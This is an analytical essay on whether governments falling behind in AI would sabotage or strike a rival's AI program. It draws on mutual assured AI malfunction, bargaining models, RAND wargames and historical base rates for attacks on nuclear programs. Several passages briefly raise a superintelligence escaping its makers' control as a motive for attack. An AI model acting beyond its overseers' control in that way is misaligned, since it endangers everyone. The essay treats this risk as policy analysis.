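No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI program to stop it from pulling ahead. Forecasts that a lagging state will do so therefore rely on theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons, and games in which people play the governments. These forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all of them.

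### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known forecast comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing for AI dominance would threaten its rivals because it could use a superintelligence to impose its will on them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

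Sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering, such as hackers degrading an AI system during training. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centers' cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that the leader could protect itself. Burying a large data center could take three to five times as long as building one above ground and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The buried data center would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

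The forecast's urgency comes from the prospect of AI systems that do AI research. In its example, a system works 100 times as fast as a human researcher and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. According to bargaining theory, a shift in power this large and fast is the most dangerous kind.

In the two-period model, a laggard could have a strong motive to attack. Suppose it has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and a 0.05 chance once the leader has superintelligence, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the laggard keeps half of today's stake if it waits. War is worth 0.9 to the laggard and waiting is worth 0.65, so it attacks. The leader could prevent this by conceding three-quarters of today's stake, but it may see no need to if it expects to win the race.

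Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The usual reason for racing to superintelligence is that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. If that is true and the rival knows it, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the race is over. An American government that races for this reason therefore can't consistently assume that China will do nothing in response.

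### A forecast and a policy

Hendrycks and his coauthors say that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, which is a forecast of what rivals would do. They separately recommend that states strengthen MAIM by spelling out which actions would bring which response, preparing better cyberattacks on AI projects, building data centers away from cities, and agreeing not to fortify the data centers.

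People can accept the forecast and reject the policy. Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason to cooperate instead of racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also worry about war but recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, nearly the opposite of leaving it exposed. Someone could also reject the forecast and still like the policy, believing that governments don't yet threaten each other's AI projects but should.

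The policy also affects whether the predicted attacks happen. If everyone believes the threat, nobody makes a bid for dominance and there is nothing to attack. Monteiro and Debs found the same pattern with visible arms programs. So we can't distinguish a world in which MAIM works perfectly from one in which nobody would ever attack, at least until someone makes a serious bid.

Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, lists three conditions for the threat of sabotage to work. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China must be willing to sabotage American projects to prevent this, and the United States must back down. If, for illustration, each condition has a 70 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, deterrence works 34 percent of the time. In 15 percent of cases China is ready to act but the United States presses on, so an attack happens. In the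 remaining 51 percent China either isn't afraid enough or isn't willing to act. Greater confidence that the United States would back down therefore raises the estimated chance that deterrence works and lowers the estimated chance of an attack. Delaney and Peter Wildeford titled their 2025 post on the subject *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*.

Existing AI projects also cast doubt on the claim that MAIM is already in force. Hendrycks and his coauthors write that several companies already have projects aimed eventually at superintelligence. Rivals have neither stopped nor visibly deterred these projects. Perhaps the projects are still too far from success to provoke anyone, but then the forecast depends on a threshold that no government has announced.

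### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies much of this debate, doubts that a lagging state would have so much to fear. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. An AGI-driven economic boom in the United States would not change that, he argues, and would be even less likely to make China vulnerable to invasion.

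Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still outbid its opponent if it cares more about the outcome. To escape this bidding, the AI leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. The lagging state could respond to both, for example by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or smuggling small nuclear devices into the leader's country in advance. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

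If Fearon is right, the laggard in the example has misjudged its future. Suppose its chance of prevailing falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. Waiting is then worth 1.0 and war is still worth 0.9, so the laggard stays at peace. His argument also implies that an attack is more dangerous today, because the leader has a nuclear deterrent too. In the original example, war was better than waiting by 0.25. If nuclear retaliation would do damage worth ten times the stake, a 2.5 percent chance of retaliation would cancel that advantage.

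The editors of the collection reply that a government could attack because it believes its rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, worries about this. Leaders have acted on exaggerated fears before. But a government that fears for its deterrent next year would still face its rival's arsenal this year, so the fear would have to be intense to prompt an attack.

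A second reply seems stronger. Fearon treats AI as a tool of states and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. A nuclear arsenal deters governments but offers no obvious protection against a superintelligence that its makers can't control, so a rival that took this danger seriously might attack even if it fully trusted its deterrent. Under Levy's definition, such an attack would not be preventive war, because it would not aim to stop a shift in power between two states. The history of declining states therefore provides little evidence about this motive.

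Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence before it exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their point is fair, but it supports caution about AI more than it supports any particular forecast of what frightened governments will do.

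### Following instead of attacking

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, points out that the AI race can lead to war only if it gives leaders a motive and deterrence then fails. He expects most of the familiar reasons for not starting a great-power war to remain, since the harm a big war would do will still be obvious.

He also doubts that China would necessarily have a motive to attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they thought China could use it more effectively. Spying on American laboratories would then be a priority, and destroying them would be self-defeating. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company. In the final chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones so close together that none will have much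 chance to exploit a lead.

This argument is stronger than it may seem, because it requires only that Chinese leaders think they can catch up, not that they think AGI is unimportant. Britain did not go to war with Germany in 1936 partly because its leaders expected rearmament to restore the balance, and a government confident in its spies and engineers would have a similar reason to wait.

The argument depends on the gap staying small, though. If the leader is six months ahead when AI research speeds up tenfold, it will do the equivalent of five years' work at the old pace before the follower reaches the same point. The follower might still steal the results, but it would need enough advanced chips to run them, and the leader would have strong reason to tighten its security. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend mutual vulnerability, but they also recommend better protection for AI secrets,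 mainly against terrorists. If that protection also locked out Chinese spies, it would remove one of China's best reasons to refrain from sabotage.

Mueller assumes that AGI won't appear before the 2030s and that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb it. Those years make following the leader attractive. He accepts that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss could feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. A laggard might even welcome retaliation in kind. Mueller compares this to chess, where a losing player may be glad to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

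### Wars to keep a monopoly

The fullest assessment of war risk comes from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyzed three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

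That reverses the usual forecast, because the attacker would be the leader. It would still be preventive war, because a state with the world's only AGI is declining relative to a rival that is about to get one. The leader would know that the technology worked, while a laggard attacking early would have to act on a prediction. The leader might also be able to use AGI to plan and carry out the attack.

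The nuclear record supports the same conclusion, since most states that struck nuclear programs were stronger than their targets. But the closest historical parallel to an AGI monopoly is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended without a war.

A critic could answer that the low estimate depends on leaders staying unimpressed by AI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone advising governments therefore faces an awkward choice, since explaining how much AI could change the world might also give leaders a reason to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI can do, but concedes that the US government has little say in this because the companies want to impress investors.

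The estimate is also about war, and most of the steps in MAIM fall short of war. Someone could therefore accept Burdette and Demelash's judgment and still expect a lot of hacking.

### What a saboteur would need to know and hit

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes that the threat of sabotage is credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither could count on knowing how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Photographs revealed a missile site in Cuba, but a data center about to produce a superintelligence may look from outside like any other busy data center.

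Hendrycks and his coauthors think an attacker wouldn't have to bomb anything. In their view, spying on most AI companies would take little more than a previously unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone, and training runs are unpredictable enough that engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

Sabotage that looks like bad luck can't deter anyone, because a threat only works if the victim knows that someone is carrying it out. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* says each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. But a victim that knows it has been sabotaged can fix the weakness and retaliate. It is therefore hard for one attack to both slow a rival down, which works best covertly, and warn it, which works best overtly.

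The two-period model gives a rough idea of which attacks would tempt a laggard. In the original example, keeping its chances at 0.5 in the second period instead of 0.05 is worth 0.45 of the stake. A cyberattack with a 30 percent chance of delaying the shift for a quarter of that period is worth only about 0.03. If nuclear retaliation would again do damage worth ten times the stake, the attack is a mistake once the chance of retaliation reaches about one in 300. A quiet intrusion probably carries a smaller risk than that, and missiles fired at an American data center surely carry a larger one. The model therefore predicts a lot of low-level interference from a frightened laggard and very few air raids.

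In one respect, delay may be worth more in AI than it was in the nuclear cases. The short delay that Stuxnet caused didn't matter much, because Iran was still years from a bomb. If two countries are six months apart in AI, delaying the leader by a year puts the other in front. That makes sabotage more attractive, and it gives the former leader the same reason to strike back.

### Reasons for doubt and reasons for worry

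Writing in October 2026, Rendall and his coauthors take no firm position on whether a lagging state would attack the AI leader. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. Attacks also might not eliminate a rival's program, and because the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

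But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. The reasons for doubt are strongest while superintelligence is hypothetical, and such evidence would weaken them just when an attack was most urgent. By then, however, the lagging state might have very little time to act, and its rival might already be much harder to hurt.

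Their other worries have less to do with preventive war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may overestimate its chances in a crisis. This is Fearon's private-information route to war, which doesn't require either state to be declining. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous, but if China attacked Taiwan, it would be very hard to tell how much the race contributed, since China's claim to the island is far older.

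### What games and models have found

Some evidence for the forecast comes from role-playing games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which players represent governments and technology companies. Players who saw their governments falling behind sometimes used military action to keep the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers had grown more concerned about this. They also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and was destabilizing.

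*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario from RAND exercises in which participants advise an American president. Participants first learned that China's leadership had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

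In their argument for MAIM, Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the fear of losing control of AI to push states toward sabotage, but in the RAND exercise it pushed participants toward a deal. Those participants were choosing policy for a country with a leading AI industry, so a laggard with less to offer in a deal might behave differently.

RAND researchers have also built mathematical models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when two states play the game only once. When he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. An earlier RAND report treats the race as a choice about whether to speed up, weighing a first-mover advantage against dangers that include war. These models can show which assumptions lead to which results, but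 not whether the assumptions hold. Root's two results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether the states expect to keep dealing with each other.

Role-play has different weaknesses. The scenario tells players that transformative AI is coming, which real leaders may doubt. Players also risk nothing by attacking, and some may want to see what happens. Saying that players "sometimes" attack doesn't give a rate, and even a careful count would measure how often they attack in a game designed to be eventful. A game with only an American team can't show what China would do. Games can still reveal which facts people ask for before they decide. In the RAND exercise, players wanted to know how long the first-mover advantage would last and how much time was left to act. A real government would probably struggle to answer either question.

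### The lead and rivals' conduct in 2026

The size of the United States' lead in AI is uncertain. President Trump says it leads China and everyone else, and Mueller describes it as the leader in frontier AI. But leading in the best models is different from leading in chips or in military use of AI, and Rendall and his coauthors call existing assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Chinese officials would therefore have no agreed figure for judging whether the gap would soon be impossible to close.

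China does not seem to be behaving like a state that expects to lose everything. Rendall and colleagues write that, in public at least, it neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American actors have almost entirely created the story of such a race. They also note that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race.

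American conduct is inconsistent. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is roughly the belief that makes a preventive attack look worthwhile. Yet his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls and allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. These sales make China less likely to fall hopelessly behind. Tighter controls would slow China down but could also bring it closer to Japan's position under the oil embargo.

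China's calm is the best available evidence against an imminent attack, but China may be calm because it doesn't believe in superintelligence, expects to catch up, or is waiting. Successful covert sabotage would not appear in the public record. The calm could also end quickly if a new system convinced Chinese leaders that they had misjudged the stakes.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war with the United States that was not about AI. Mueller had warned that AI facilities could be attacked in such a conflict. The bombing shows that a much weaker state can hit data centers when it is already at war, but it is not evidence that fear of falling behind in AI would lead a state to start a war.

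The lagging state could also be the United States. Jacob Stokes, an American security analyst, has written that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI first, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centers involved, possibly before the system was finished.

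## What historical frequencies can say about attacks on AI programs

There are no known attacks on a leading AI program, so a forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of similar past situations, and count how many ended in an attack. But an AI race resembles several kinds of past rivalry, and how often they ended in an attack varies widely from one kind to another.

### Four candidates

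Two great powers competing over AI might be going through a power transition, and the one that fell behind would be in acute decline. If advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons, the better comparison is with nuclear programs, either of weaker states or of great-power rivals.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transitions (Allison's list) | Any war between the two states | 12 of 16 | 75% |
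| Power shifts between great-power enemies (Lee's list) | War started by the declining state | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Great powers in acute decline | Any war close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 | 6–22% |
| Nuclear programs, mostly of weaker states | Strikes outside a war already under way | 3 of about 30 | 10% |
| Nuclear programs of great-power rivals | Strikes outside a war already under way | 0 of 3 | 0% |

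The 18 declines come from MacDonald and Parent. The three weaker states are Iraq, Iran and Syria. The great-power cases are the Soviet bomb up to 1954, the Chinese bomb before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969.

Part of the gap between 75 percent and 6 percent comes from the different lengths of time the studies covered. Allison's rivalries could last for generations, while MacDonald and Parent looked for wars close to the moment when one state overtook another. If two rivals have a 2 percent chance of war each year, the chance is 55 percent over forty years and 10 percent over five. AI forecasts usually cover a few years, so a forecaster who uses a rate from a study of longer periods will overstate the risk unless they convert it to a shorter one.

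The rate of war also depends on which cases are included. Lee included only pairs of enemies, whereas MacDonald and Parent included every great power that lost a place in the ranking by GDP. MacDonald and Parent's method finds no American decline since 1870, which Zelikow thinks will surprise any student of the United States. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted five waves of American worry about decline between the 1950s and 1988, and Zelikow adds at least two earlier ones and one or two since. None led the United States to attack the rival it feared. Adding eight such waves to the 18 cases would lower the rate of war to between 4 and 15 percent.

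The nuclear rates depend just as much on which countries are counted. Most of the thirty countries that explored building a bomb had no enemy likely to attack them. Counting only the eight weaker states whose programs a rival struck, or seriously considered striking, outside a war raises the rate from 10 percent to 38 percent (three of eight).

In those three cases the attackers were also militarily stronger than their targets, whereas a laggard attacking a leader would be weaker. Besides Pakistan and Libya, Fuhrmann names one more government that considered attacking a stronger rival's nuclear sites, Egypt, which planned to destroy Israel's Dimona plant during the 1967 crisis. Pakistan, Libya and Egypt never carried out these attacks. The record of attacks on weaker states is therefore a better guide to whether an AI leader would attack a follower than to whether a laggard would attack the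 leader, which is the usual forecast.

For an attack by a laggard on a nuclear-armed leader, the great-power rivals are the closest match. Unfortunately, they are also the smallest class.

### What no attacks in three cases can show

It would be rash to conclude from three peaceful cases that the chance of an attack is zero. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, gives a less extreme estimate. If k of n past cases ended in an attack, the estimated chance for the next one is:

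(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before looking at any cases, every possible rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with an attack and one without. With no attacks in three cases, the estimate is 1/5, or 20 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the imaginary attack. A forecaster could keep the same three real cases but start from the 10 percent rate for nuclear programs in general, giving that rate the weight of two cases. The total would then be 0.2 of an imaginary attack in five cases, for an estimate of 4 percent.

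Another method avoids choosing a starting point by asking how high the true rate could be before the peaceful record became surprising. If each case has a chance p of ending in an attack, the chance that all n pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three cases, the upper bound is about 63 percent. Three peaceful cases are too few to rule out even quite high rates, just as three heads in a row are weak evidence that a coin is biased. The bound doesn't imply that a rate of 63 percent is likely. With no attacks in 20 cases, Laplace's rule gives about 4.5 percent and the upper bound falls to about 14 percent. Getting the bound below 5 percent would take 59 cases without an attack.

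Dividing the cases into years enlarges the sample but does not lower the estimated risk of an attack over a whole standoff. The United States worried about the Soviet bomb for ten years (1945 to 1954) and about the Chinese bomb for roughly four (1961 to 1964), and the Soviet Union faced a nuclear China for six (1964 to 1969). Those 20 years without an attack give an estimate of 4.5 percent per year. Over the six or seven years that these standoffs lasted on average, that adds up to about 27 percent, compared with the original estimate of 20 percent.

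Both methods also assume that the cases are independent and that each has the same chance of ending in an attack, and neither assumption is true here. The United States was the possible attacker in two of the three cases, and China was the target in two. American restraint in 1964 depended partly on what the Soviet Union might do. If the three cases are only as informative as two independent ones, Laplace's estimate rises to 25 percent and the upper bound to 78 percent. The larger classes have the same problem. Israel struck all three of the weaker states, so those cases may be better evidence about Israel than about how governments in general treat a rival's program.

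The cases also differed. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in 1945 and dozens by 1953. A rate averaged over such different situations may not describe any of them.

Researchers can learn more from a small sample by studying how close each case came to the event in question. Bennett's chapter on the risk of nuclear weapons use has only two actual uses to draw on, so it examines twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated it or might have considered it, along with thirteen close calls involving accidental or unauthorized detonation. For attacks on nuclear programs, this approach would distinguish American planning against China, which no president approved, from the raid on Pakistan that Indira Gandhi approved and then canceled. Both would count as non-attacks in a simple tally, although India came much closer to attacking. But someone has to judge how close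 each case came, and historians who know that no attack followed may underestimate it.

### War, strikes and sabotage

These figures also depend on how a forecaster defines an attack. The 10 percent rate for nuclear programs includes both wars and strikes, while the rate for large wars alone is 7 percent.

Covert action has been more common than open strikes. Researchers report in a Georgia Tech article that at least four countries have targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programs. Nine of thirty programs would be 30 percent, three times the rate for open strikes. The researchers define targeting as capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. That definition includes the race to capture German scientists during the Second World War, which was not sabotage, but leaves out damage to equipment, such as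 the Stuxnet worm's attack on Iranian centrifuges. The count also leaves out operations that nobody discovered, so the true rate of covert action is probably higher.

A forecaster shouldn't apply the rate for one kind of attack to another. RAND's estimate for AI shows how easily this happens. In the first version of their paper, Burdette and Demelash compared the chance of a "preventive war" to keep a monopoly on AGI with the chance of one to prevent a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive "attacks" instead, but its low estimate is still only for war.

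Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the actions China might take against American AI from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, untraceable sabotage (such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables), the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He expects the more severe actions to be much less likely. He thinks that if China expected an American superintelligence to disempower it, there would be about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. This figure is a personal judgment about the whole range of actions, so it can't be used as the chance of war. Six months is also a long delay for sabotage to cause, since Stuxnet probably delayed Iran by a year at most and many smaller intrusions would do far less.

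### Adjusting for speed and retaliation

Any historical rate needs adjusting for the ways AI differs from the cases it is based on. The size of each adjustment depends on which cases the forecaster starts with. A rate based on great-power nuclear rivals, for example, already reflects some of the danger of attacking a strong state.

An AI-driven power shift could be much larger and faster than ordinary decline, which should raise the estimate. The increase should be largest if the estimate is based on the 18 great powers, which mostly fell behind over years or decades. It should be smaller if the estimate is based on nuclear programs, since a bomb also changes the balance of power suddenly. MacDonald and Parent write in their Belfer Center summary that great powers retrenched more when they declined faster, which is a reason to be cautious about raising the estimate. But none of those declines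 was nearly as fast as the change that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, so the pattern may not hold for AI.

The risk of nuclear retaliation lowers the estimate for war and for missile strikes, probably by more than any other difference from the historical cases. None of the great powers on Lee's list had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq, Iran or Syria. Even the great-power nuclear cases need some adjustment, because the targets had either no nuclear weapons or forces that might not have survived a surprise attack. An attacker today would face a far more capable American or Chinese arsenal.

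Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states will accept substantial harm to themselves to stop a program they see as a serious threat. This is a reason to keep the estimate above zero, but the targets in their study had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The estimate for covert sabotage needs a much smaller reduction, since few people would expect a nuclear response to a corrupted training run.

### Whether an attack would achieve anything

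In 1914 German leaders could hope to defeat Russia and end the threat from its growing power for a generation. A state that is behind in AI today could not hope to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so an attack could at most gain it time. This is a reason to estimate a lower chance of attack than the rate of preventive war in power transitions before 1945. There is less reason to go below the rate of attacks on nuclear programs, because most of those attacks also gained only time.

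The time an attacker would gain depends on how quickly the damaged program recovers. The strikes on Iran destroyed its only uranium conversion plant and probably many of its roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges, according to *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, from the European think tank ECFR. But nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not running may be salvageable, and Iran still has many people who know how to use them, although Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. Ephraim Asculai, a nuclear specialist interviewed in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), thinks the strikes significantly delayed Iran's nuclear program but left the country with the resources to rebuild.

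Reports differ on whether Iran has been repairing its damaged nuclear sites. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* cites a February 2026 assessment that Iran was clearing debris, trying to restore damaged sites and moving equipment to deeper ones. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair work at any damaged site.

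An AI program might recover sooner. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, it will install as many chips in the next year as it has today. New deliveries could then replace the loss of 90 percent of the stock in about 11 months. Copies of the AI models and the knowledge of how to build them could survive elsewhere. Destroying chip factories would do more lasting harm, but attacking those in Taiwan would be much more than a strike on one AI program.

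If an AI program can recover quickly from a strike, a single strike is less worthwhile, so a government should be less likely to start attacking. If it attacks anyway, quick recovery could lead to more attacks, because the government would have to keep hitting the program to maintain the delay. Expecting quick recovery can therefore lower the forecast probability of any attack while raising the number of attacks forecast if one occurs.

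### What the rival can see, and whom it would have to stop

Nuclear programs produce fairly clear signs, such as reactors, enrichment plants and eventually a test. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal how large a data center is but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the AI is. Outsiders will know still less if companies keep their best models for internal use. A government waiting for proof that its rival is about to pull ahead may never get it, which lowers the chance of a deliberate, well-timed attack. But poor visibility also makes a frightened government more likely to attack a program that wasn't close to success. The first effect looks stronger for missile strikes, because leaders would need a very good reason to risk nuclear war.

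Governments ran the nuclear programs, whereas several private companies lead American AI development. Destroying one company's data centers would leave its competitors free to continue, so an attacker would have to hit more targets and would be more likely to start a war. This should lower the estimate for strikes. Having several companies may raise the estimate for sabotage, though, because it gives an attacker more ways in. Private ownership also makes a deal harder, because a government can't promise that companies will slow down unless it is willing to force them to, and a country that is behind has more reason to attack if it sees no prospect of a deal.

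### How frightened the laggard would be

Many leaders may still doubt that AGI is coming or that it would change the balance of power, whereas no government doubted after Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked. This doubt lowers the estimated likelihood of every kind of attack. Delaney suggests that influential people in China are more skeptical than influential Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A commenter on his essay about war expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product.

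A forecaster who lowers the estimate because leaders are skeptical today should be ready to raise it again after a single convincing demonstration. The RAND paper, as quoted by Import AI, finds the odds of an attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead.

Fear also depends on who owns the program. Fuhrmann found that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies had tried to build the bomb. If AI followed this pattern, China's program would be a more likely target than America's, which again doesn't match the usual forecast. But American democracy may not reassure Chinese leaders. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests.

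Nobody has measured how large any of these adjustments should be. Suppose a forecaster starts from 10 percent and applies four of them, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The errors could multiply to a factor of 16, so the result might be as low as 0.6 percent or above 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability.
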